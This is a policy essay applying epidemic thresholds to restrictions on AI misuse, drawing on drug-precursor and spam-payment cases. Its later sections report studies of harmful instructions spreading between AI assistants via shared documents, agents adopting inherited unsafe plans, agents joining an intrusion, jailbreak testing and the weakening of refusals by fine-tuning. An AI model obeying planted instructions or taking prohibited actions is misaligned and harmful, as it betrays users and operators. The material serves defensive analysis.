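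Precursor controls have nevertheless worked in some places. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray reviewed studies of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine. The effects of successful controls, which included a doubling of price and a 43% drop in recent drug use, lasted from a few months to seven years. Controls failed when they covered chemicals that producers were not using, when they targeted small operations, or when suppliers found new sources or routes. The cold-medicine laws are an example of targeting small operations, since their clearest effects were on labs making less than half a pound at a time.

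These explanations are easier to give after a restriction than before it. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* notes that it is still unclear why a few supply reductions worked when similar efforts did not. The dramatic cases also attract the most attention, so the 1995 result is a poor guide to what an average restriction will achieve.

### Spam and the banks that handled its payments

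Spammers in the early 2010s mostly worked on commission. An *affiliate programme* ran the online shops, took payments and arranged delivery. It paid spammers typically 30% to 50% of each sale they brought in. To sell anything, a programme needed domain names for its shops, servers to host them and a bank to receive card payments.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied which of the supplies spammers rely on would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and identified the shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. They placed more than 100 orders and traced the receiving bank for 76.

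| Supply | Concentration | Cost and time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 each in bulk; minutes |
| Web hosting | The largest host had just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month; available on demand |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Set-up fees and withheld revenue; days or weeks |

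Even a concentrated supply is a poor target if sellers can easily switch suppliers. One company registered almost 40% of the domains, but about 900 others could have done so. By contrast, few banks would knowingly accept these sellers. A bank that did accept them usually held back part of each seller's revenue, commonly 10% for three to six months, in case buyers demanded refunds. A seller whose account closed could lose all the money held back.

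The 95% figure covers only the banks that sellers were using, not others they could have switched to. Levchenko and colleagues checked for switching by continuing to place orders for four months. Many programmes changed banks, several of them to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, but three major programmes selling medicines moved to it. However, nobody was systematically closing the programmes' accounts at the time.

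Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to pay for certain types of purchase through the banks on the list. A few test purchases would update the list faster than a seller could open an account at another bank. In practice, from late 2011, companies whose products the shops were selling or copying made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which put pressure on the banks receiving the money.

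### What happened when banks closed the accounts

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and combined the results with records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

Accounts also closed for other reasons, so the two kinds of closure can be compared. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts closed. The percentages combine some of the study's categories.

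| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made sellers of medicines much more likely to change banks but no more likely to stop selling. For software, 6 of 16 accounts had no further successful purchase after a complaint, twice the share expected without complaints (about 3 of 16). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

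The better evidence on software comes from the sellers. In November 2011 one programme, OEMPay, told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote one participant in a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later a post reported that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the closures to one software company, which complained about every programme and then pursued each new account the programme opened. Banks did not want the programmes as customers because they were certain to bring further complaints.

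Other events may have contributed. A Latvian bank that handled payments for several software programmes collapsed at about the same time, and Visa had tightened its rules a few months earlier. Two programmes survived by removing the complaining company's products from their shops and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands.

Sellers of medicines, who had a larger and more profitable business, adapted in more ways. Some replaced branded drugs with generics so that brand owners would have no grounds to complain. Others disguised what they were selling. In 2010 close to 90% of their transactions carried the correct code for medicines, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries.

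Some programmes tried to screen out test purchases by asking new customers for a photo of their driving licence or a scan of a prescription. This also drove away real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Substitution can therefore be costly even when it succeeds. A forced change of bank, for example, could cost a programme more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

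The screening also makes the results harder to interpret, because when a shop refused an order, the researchers could not always tell whether it had lost its bank account or had recognised them as investigators. The purchases covered only Visa cards, and neither study measured whether people received less spam or bought fewer counterfeit goods overall.

Programmes that lost card payments tried bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, but the software sellers apparently had little success. Cryptocurrency is much easier to use now than in 2012, so cutting off card payments may be less effective against newer businesses, such as nudify apps.

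### Recovery time and repeated enforcement

The recovery times are only roughly comparable because they measure different things in each market. Emotet's is the time until a supplier returned, the 18 months after the 1995 shortage cover the recovery of drug use and its harms, and the spam figures show whether a shop could still take money.

| Supply cut off | Concentration | Replacement | Recovery | Later enforcement |
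|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | One group controlled it, but it had competitors | Gangs could buy access elsewhere | Emotet returned in about 10 months; effect on ransomware unknown | Repeated operations from 2024 |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | A few factories worldwide | Producers needed another large source | Nearly complete within 18 months | New laws, each with gaps |
| Cold medicines, 2004–2006 | Many shops | Imports already supplied about half the market | No drop in use detected; labs had not recovered after a year | Permanent restrictions |
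| Card payments for software | A few banks | Days or weeks, plus lost revenue | Many programmes closed | Complaints against each new account |
| Card payments for medicines | A few banks | Days or weeks, plus lost revenue | Most programmes changed banks | Less systematic complaints |

The 1995 action and the cold-medicine laws restricted the same chemicals but had very different results. The 1995 action affected the large suppliers that most of the market depended on, while the later laws affected small producers who already had large competitors abroad. The useful measure of concentration is therefore how much of the final market depends on the restricted supply and how much spare capacity competing suppliers have.

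Replacement time matters most when enforcement is repeated. Suppose a seller needs three weeks to replace a payment account. The seller cannot sell about 5% of the time if each account lasts a year, and about 38% of the time if each lasts five weeks. But a seller who can replace a domain name in an hour loses almost no time, even if the authorities remove a domain every week.

Sellers can reduce the interruption by keeping spare suppliers. One programme selling medicines, 33Drugs, used accounts at four banks between July 2011 and January 2012. A test purchase reveals only the account that handled it, so investigators have to buy repeatedly to find the others. But keeping several accounts costs money, and small programmes may not be able to afford it.

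Repeated enforcement can make a business unprofitable even if the seller manages to replace every account it loses. Suppose each account costs a seller $100,000 in opening costs and withheld revenue, and the seller makes $20,000 a week. An account then has to last more than five weeks to make a profit. If complaints get each account closed after four weeks, the seller does better to stop. This may explain why the software programmes closed and the more profitable sellers of medicines did not.

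The five-week mark in this example resembles an epidemic threshold, but a seller who has closed can reopen as soon as accounts start to last longer, whereas a disease that has died out does not return until someone reintroduces it. The software company therefore had to keep making test purchases after the shops had closed.

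## Where AI misuse resembles linked infections and where it does not

Epidemic thresholds apply to AI misuse only where something spreads from one user or AI agent to another. Most people get an AI model, a computer or a payment account from a supplier, not from someone who already misuses it. Restricting such an enabler reduces the harm at most in proportion to the share of misuse it stops, so a partial restriction does not make the remaining misuse die out.

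### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell use the Misuse Chain to sort interventions by when they act. At the capabilities stage, an intervention can change which capabilities exist or who has them. At the harm stage, a platform can remove a fake image or label it. At the response stage, society can punish the offender, compensate victims or change the rules.

The first stage offers the most places to intervene. A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, filter requests or check who its customers are. A cloud company can refuse to rent out computing power. Other interventions target inputs other than AI. For example, a social media platform could make it harder to run many fake accounts by asking for identification or charging a small subscription.

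Non-AI inputs sometimes matter more than the model. In 2021, two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could propose poisons instead. The program, which they had built from public data and software, listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours on a 2015 laptop. Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting access to such programs, but they think controls on making the chemicals, such as screening synthesis orders, are probably more important.

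The stages also affect each other. An invisible mark in a model's output helps a platform find a fake image later, though it doesn't prevent someone from making the image. The response to one misuse can also take a capability away from the next person who tries. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments added tests to distinguish people from programs.

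In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) traces a similar chain from the use of an AI system to the harm in more than 200 recorded incidents. Hoffmann separates misuse, where only the user intends harm, from *harm by design*, where the developer does too. Nudify apps are harm by design here, but under Anderljung and Hazell's broader definition they are misuse. The distinction affects where to intervene, because a developer who intends the harm won't add safeguards, so a restriction has to act on that developer's own suppliers. However, outsiders often can't see which model a system uses, so they can't always tell misuse from harm by design.

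### Required steps and alternative routes

Most misuses have several possible routes, although the word "chain" suggests a single sequence. One way to show these routes is to join required steps with AND and alternatives with OR.

Take a village photography competition that bans AI pictures. To cheat, somebody needs a picture and a way to enter it:

(hosted image generator OR (open-weight model AND powerful computer)) AND (website OR paper form)

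This gives four routes, since either source of pictures works with either way of entering. A *cut set* is a set of steps whose removal closes every route. The smallest cut sets here have two steps each: the hosted generator and the open-weight model; the hosted generator and the powerful computer; and the website and the paper form. Removing any one step therefore leaves a route open. Removing both ways of entering would stop the cheats but also end the competition.

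A strict prerequisite is a cut set with only one member. If the organisers abolish the paper form, the website becomes a strict prerequisite for entering. People can still make AI pictures, but anyone who wants to enter one must use the website, where the organisers can ask every entrant for the original camera file.

The diagram shows which routes a restriction leaves open, but not how many people will take them. Suppose 100 people would cheat, 80 with the hosted generator and 20 with their own computers. If the generator starts refusing and 30 of the 80 switch to an open-weight model, 50 people still cheat. The restriction has prevented half of the cheating, although 80% of the cheaters would have used the generator.

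### Matching the epidemic model term by term

Some terms in the model of linked diseases have a fairly close counterpart in AI misuse, and others have one only in special cases.

| Epidemic term | Closest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A person, an account or an AI agent | The person who misuses a model is usually not the person harmed |
| First infection | Obtaining the enabler | Most people who obtain it use it legitimately |
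| Second infection | Misusing it | People choose to misuse a model; nobody chooses to catch hepatitis D |
| Contact | Anyone to whom a user could pass a file, method or message | No counterpart if everyone gets the enabler from a supplier |
| Transmissibility | Probability that a user passes it to a given contact, who adopts it | No counterpart without such contacts |
| Recovery | Losing access or giving up the misuse | No counterpart for a downloaded model or a remembered method |

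Recovering from the first disease does not always remove the prerequisite for the second. In Newman and Ferrario's model, a past infection with the first disease is enough, so that disease resembles a downloaded open-weight AI model, which the user keeps. Access to a hosted model is more like infection with hepatitis B, which hepatitis D requires. Closing a misuser's account removes the prerequisite, much as curing hepatitis B would.

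The second infection is a poorer match for AI misuse. In the epidemic model, the people harmed by the second disease also spread it. People pictured in fake nudes are harmed but do not start making fake nudes as a result, so a single misuser can have thousands of victims without creating another misuser.

Newman and Ferrario's example of phones and apps has a similar limit. If people buy the phone because of an advertisement rather than a friend's recommendation, the app still requires the phone, but the phone is not spreading from person to person.

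### Why a partial restriction usually has no threshold

Suppose that a number of people would misuse an enabler, that each would cause the same harm, and that none of them influences the others. A restriction stops a share *f* of them, and a share *s* of those stopped find another route. The harm then falls by

*f*(1 − *s*)

Restricting a step that misuse requires can't prevent a larger share of the harm than the share of misusers it stops. Stopping half of the misusers prevents half of the harm if none of them switch to another method, and less if any do. Restricting a second required step reduces the harm further. If each restriction independently stops half of the people who reach it, a quarter get through both. But the harm reaches zero only if at least one required step is closed to everyone.

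The share of requests a filter blocks can differ greatly from the share of people it stops, so a provider's count of blocked requests does not show how much misuse it prevented. If a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and each person tries ten times, about 65% of people succeed at least once, assuming that the attempts are independent. If the misuse instead takes ten successful requests in a row without retries, a filter that catches only 10% stops about 65% of people.

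The calculation is different if people get the enabler only from other users. Suppose each new user would pass it to two others when nobody else has it. Blocking a share of these transfers then lowers the reproduction number from 2 by the same share. The table compares the harm that remains in this case, calculated with the SIR model, with the harm that remains when everyone gets the enabler from a supplier.

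| Share blocked | Harm remaining, no contagion | Harm remaining, with contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 92% |
| 25% | 75% | 73% |
| 40% | 60% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | close to 0 |
| 75% | 25% | close to 0 |

Contagion adds little to the effect of a restriction until the restriction nears the threshold, which here means blocking 50% of transfers. An authority that can block only a quarter of transfers gains almost nothing from the enabler being contagious.

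The threshold also disappears if some people keep getting the enabler independently. If 100 people a month do so, and each user passes it to an average of R others, with R below 1, each month's group eventually grows to about 100/(1 − R) people. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.5, a 44% reduction, shrinks that total by 80%, from 1,000 to 200. Even if R fell to zero, 100 people a month would still get the enabler independently.

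A market can stop suddenly for economic reasons, without contagion, as may have happened among sellers of counterfeit software. But if its sellers have different costs, it may shrink gradually as one after another stops making a profit.

### What spreads, and what merely has to be present

Methods of getting around AI safeguards could plausibly spread from user to user, as could altered versions of open-weight models and harmful instructions that one AI agent passes to another. The effect of restricting an enabler of misuse depends on whether the enabler spreads, the misuse spreads, or both do.

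If people share an altered model but each decides independently whether to misuse it, the amount of misuse is roughly proportional to how many people have the model. Stopping the model's spread would stop the misuse, but there is no second threshold at which misuse dies out while the model remains common. In Newman and Ferrario's phase diagram, the second disease can die out while the first remains common, but only because the second is contagious too.

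The reverse can also happen: a supplier provides the enabler, and the misuse spreads between people. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues mention a non-AI example, the "Cinnamon Challenge", in which people damaged their lungs by swallowing spoonfuls of cinnamon. The challenge spread through social media, while the cinnamon came from ordinary shops. A method for misusing a hosted model could spread the same way among people who each got access from the provider.

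The simple random-mixing calculation gave the wrong threshold for linked diseases, but it may be the better one for AI misuse because a provider's customers may be scattered through the population. With an average of three contacts per person and a T2 of 0.4, a method of misuse would die out if fewer than 83% of people had access to the model. The limit would be 50% if access itself had spread from person to person, so the restriction on a centrally supplied model could be much milder. The 83% limit is probably too high for a specialised tool, though, because people who use such tools tend to know one another.

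These figures also assume what Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues call a *simple contagion*, in which the risk of transmission rises in proportion to exposure. Ideas and behaviour often spread as *complex contagions*. For example, a person may ignore one friend's suggestion but follow it when several friends agree. The threshold then depends on how people respond to repeated exposure as well as on how many contacts they have.

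### Measured spread between AI agents

Researchers can measure spread more easily between AI agents than between people because they can record what each agent reads and writes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations in which AI personal assistants worked for different users and had no direct contact, but read documents other assistants had written. The researchers placed a harmful instruction in a few documents and counted an assistant as infected if it retained the instruction's goal.

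The largest test ran four models on three networks of 30 assistants each. The table shows how many others each infected assistant infected. The last column, calculated from the early figure, gives the share of transmissions that would have to be blocked to bring that figure down to 1.

| Model | Infected in steps 0–15 | Infected in steps 16–30 | Share to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 24% |
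| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 53% |

The early figures are all above 1, and the later ones fall below 1 as uninfected assistants run out, as in an epidemic. The instruction eventually reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. The estimates are rough because each early figure is based on only 19 to 30 infections, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers had refined the instruction to make it spread, so the results don't show how often an accidental instruction would spread.

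Limited contact with infected documents slowed the spread more than the assistants' resistance did. In a set of smaller simulations, assistants that read an infected document adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. The number of infections therefore grew by about one assistant every two steps, instead of doubling at regular intervals.

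Transmission was also very uneven. Across the 12 large runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single document led to 22 of the 30 infections, directly or through the assistants it infected. Screening the most widely read documents should therefore prevent more infections than screening the same number at random, much as treating the best-connected people does in a network with hubs. Screening documents may also be necessary, because an infected document can reinfect an assistant after somebody has cleared its memory. The SIR model doesn't include a lasting source of infection like this, which is closer to a contaminated well.

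These simulations do have a strict prerequisite, because the instruction could spread only among assistants that kept a memory between tasks and wrote files for others to read. Operators supply both features, and neither spreads from one assistant to another. If an operator turned off memory in a randomly chosen 40% of assistants, a reproduction number of 1.6 would fall to about 0.96, below the threshold of 1 for sustained spread. Restricting the prerequisite could therefore control the harm, although the users of those assistants would lose a feature they value.

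An idea that spreads between AI agents can keep spreading after it has stopped being harmful. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents pass on in messages, ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. In a chain of brief meetings between agents, some ideas kept infecting new agents at the same rate while their content faded. For example, a message about American dominance became a remark that the agents depended on a common type of computer system. A reproduction number for such a message would overstate the spread of the harm.

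Their rule for when an idea spreads has the same form as an epidemic threshold. If an infected agent has a probability *p* of infecting each agent it meets, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each meets more than 1/*p* others, or more than five if *p* is 0.2.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. In teams of six coding agents, the AI-supremacy idea spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave it almost complete immunity. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". A warning is so easy to add that an operator can give it to every agent without working out what share would be enough.

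### Rare failures that other agents copy

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemic terms to agents that break rules without anyone asking them to. Anderljung and Hazell's definition classes such rule-breaking as malfunction, not misuse, but the argument about thresholds is the same. An agent is susceptible while its record of the task is clean, exposed once it has received another agent's unsafe plan, and infected once it acts on the plan or passes it on. It recovers if it corrects itself or somebody isolates or resets it, but it can then become infected again.

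In the simplest version of the model, the reproduction number is the number of times an infected agent hands work to others, multiplied by the probability that each recipient adopts the unsafe plan. If an agent makes three handoffs and 40% of recipients adopt the plan and pass it on, the reproduction number is 1.2. Limiting the agent to two handoffs lowers it to 0.8.

Making first failures rarer does not change how far each one spreads. Suppose a company's agents make a million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one failure is 63%, and halving the failure rate lowers it to 39%. When failures are much rarer than this, halving their rate roughly halves the chance of an outbreak. Measures against handoffs or adoption can stop an outbreak from growing once it has started.

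Wu and colleagues tested one part of this account, the adoption of unsafe plans, by giving four models 20 simulated tasks. The models took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time on ordinary versions of the tasks, but 40% to 95% of the time when they took over another agent's unfinished unsafe work. The rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly asked the same model for the harmful action. Low failure rates in ordinary testing are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave after exposure.

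Each model attempted each version of a task only once, and the unsafe work came from a model with weakened safeguards. The tests also stopped after one handoff, so they show that models can be susceptible to unsafe work passed to them, but not that it would keep spreading from model to model.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents may have recruited one another, found the board independently or started from the same information. Cutting communication between agents would prevent recruitment but not necessarily the other two.

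### Reproduction numbers that do not measure spread

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) examined 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They tracked mentions of 47 capabilities and estimated reproduction numbers of 2.33 for those they classed as benign, 3.53 for dual-use and 1.26 for risky. Numbers above 1 are evidence of contagion only if the method could have given a number below 1. An agent that mentions a capability may not have it, so even a sound estimate would describe the spread of mentions rather than the capabilities themselves.

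The estimates come from the formula 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of agents who had mentioned a given capability, out of all those who had mentioned any capability. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the result exceeds 1 whenever any agent has mentioned the capability. The formula comes from a model in which infection has settled at a steady level and *f* is the share infected at one time, but the study used the share who had mentioned the capability at any point during 12 days.

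A separate test checked whether the mentions were timed as if agents were copying each other. The timing was unlikely to be due to chance for benign and dual-use capabilities, but it was consistent with chance for risky ones (p = 0.993). Many owners may have set up their agents in similar ways.

The study also concludes that this talk is hard to suppress, because its reproduction numbers stay above 1 even after a modelled 70% cut in transmission and faster recovery. But the published values match a calculation that reduces *f*, and the formula can't give a result below 1 however small *f* becomes. The paper states that the reproduction number falls in proportion to transmission, so a 70% cut would lower the figure for risky capabilities from 1.26 to 0.38, far below the threshold of 1. The study therefore provides no good evidence that risky talk would survive a partial restriction.

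Wang (2026) is more cautious about a similar problem in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality that occurs when developers train models on text written by other models. Wang treats models and collections of training data as two populations that infect each other, and finds that detecting and removing AI-written text has the greatest effect on the reproduction number. But Wang warns that the paper's rankings of interventions "reflect the model's algebraic structure, not empirically measured effect sizes". The reproduction number of 2.62 in the main scenario also depends on assumed rates.

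Wang also compared the equations with a simulation of individual models and data collections. The two agreed closely when connections were dense and even (an R² of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but poorly when a fifth of the models had ten times the traffic of the rest (0.29). Traffic was concentrated in this way in the experiments with personal assistants. A target based on an average reproduction number, such as blocking 24% or 53% of transmissions, could therefore be far wrong for a real network of agents.

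### Differences that contagion does not remove

Even where something does spread, people who misuse AI adapt deliberately, whereas a virus adapts to a drug only by evolving resistance. Criminals who lost a supplier often found another, and a misuser can likewise switch to another branch of the AND/OR diagram. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell argue that some detection methods work best when their details stay secret, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are. However, outsiders can't check whether a secret method works.

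A few people may also account for most of the harm. Suppose 990 people would each cause one unit of harm with a model, and ten more capable people would each cause 1,000. A restriction that stops all 990 would stop 99% of the people but prevent only 9% of the harm. Stopping the other ten would prevent 91%. The limit of proportionality applies to shares of harm, which can differ greatly from shares of people. The most infectious assistants were easy to identify because many others read their documents, but a person planning a severe attack may have no more contacts than most people and strong reasons to avoid attention.

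Knowledge can't be withdrawn once it has spread. Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions on publishing AI research blunt but sometimes justified, and mention secrecy orders on patents as an extreme option. Both measures can work only before publication. Afterwards, the only way to prevent misuse is to block other steps, preferably ones that a misuser must repeat, such as buying ingredients, renting computing power or opening accounts.

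The most important difference for policy is that restricting an image model can also block legitimate uses, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Preventing hepatitis B, by contrast, would be worthwhile even if hepatitis D did not exist. Early restrictions are often blunt because whoever imposes them knows little about what will happen later. For example, when Anderljung and Hazell wrote their paper, the image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

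Hoffmann notes that people often attack AI systems to misuse them. These attacks have few legitimate uses. Like hepatitis B infections, they are harmful in themselves, and preventing them burdens ordinary users comparatively little. A developer that secures its systems against them can prevent some later misuse without deciding which customers deserve access.

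## Restricting model access, fine-tuning and tools

An attacker who wants AI to break into a computer network needs a capable model and software tools for it to operate, and may also want to fine-tune the model. Providers can restrict access to the models they host, but nobody controls who uses a downloaded model, what they train it to do, or most of the tools it can operate. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld a new model from the public because of its hacking ability, and about seven months later anyone could download a comparable one.

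### Bans, identity checks and tiers

The simplest restriction on a hosted model is to ban the accounts of people who misuse it. As with the payment accounts of shops advertised in spam, a ban achieves little if the user can open another account within minutes.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open a new account, because they would need somebody else's documents. Techzine reports that Anthropic revised its privacy policy so that from July 2026 it could ask individual users for government identification and biometric data.

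*Tiered access* gives users more of a model's abilities if they prove more about themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers to security professionals since October 2026:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
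| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The company must also confirm that it runs background checks and uses logins that resist phishing. Secure logins matter because an attacker who can't get approved might steal an approved user's account.

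Anthropic normally retains members' data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients. It cannot yet sell a product that lets clients prompt the models themselves, which would give unvetted people access.

### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities* (software flaws that an attacker can use to crash or take over a computer) and writing *exploits* (programs that use those flaws). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

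Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

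The public waited nine weeks, until June 9, when Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead.

The classifiers also screen for *distillation*, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Someone with access to a hosted model could use distillation to make a permanent copy of some of its abilities, which the provider could not withdraw.

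Access to the unfiltered abilities widened more slowly. In August, Anthropic announced that its code-scanning product would use Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October, six months after the first announcement, individual professionals could apply for a Mythos model with fewer filters. In late November, Anthropic extended the newer Mythos 5.2 to vetted government security teams in the United States (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

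The classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average is a poor measure of the burden on security researchers and biologists, who routinely ask about the filtered subjects. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

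### When comparable models became available

In a draft announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Its lead over other companies' hosted models did not last long. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports AISI results from the end of April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

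Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tasks, tools and feedback.

In later tests by AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview regained the lead, completing the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. It also became the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. A model on general release can still have restrictions on its use. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a separate access programme for security professionals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

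Open-weight models matter more for substitution, because no provider can filter requests or ban users. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 well below the newest hosted models. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed.

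Its successor closed most of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers comparable to Mythos 5 or somewhat weaker.

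Other estimates of the lag are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured it in July on separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI and CAISI have also published comparisons of general ability.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind hosted models |
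|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
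| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months. The July figures may slightly overstate the lag, because AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance. The simulated networks in that study also lacked active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

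An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses some ability but spends little money. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's service and on downloaded weights

Hacking with AI does not usually require fine-tuning. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that general-purpose models can do many things nobody specifically tuned them to do. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Fine-tuning matters more when a general model does a specialised job badly, as when people adapt an image model to depict a particular person.

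A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own service receives the customer's data, trains the model and runs it. The provider can therefore screen the data, test whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Screening the data is not enough by itself, because training on harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's refusals.

Nobody can do this screening once users have downloaded a model's weights, and those users can also remove its safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

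If a provider turns a customer away, the customer can switch to an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough for the job. Screening hosted fine-tuning still protects the provider's most capable models, which have no downloadable equivalent for several months.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model was trained to refuse to share, but a model that never saw the material has to learn it first.

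O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

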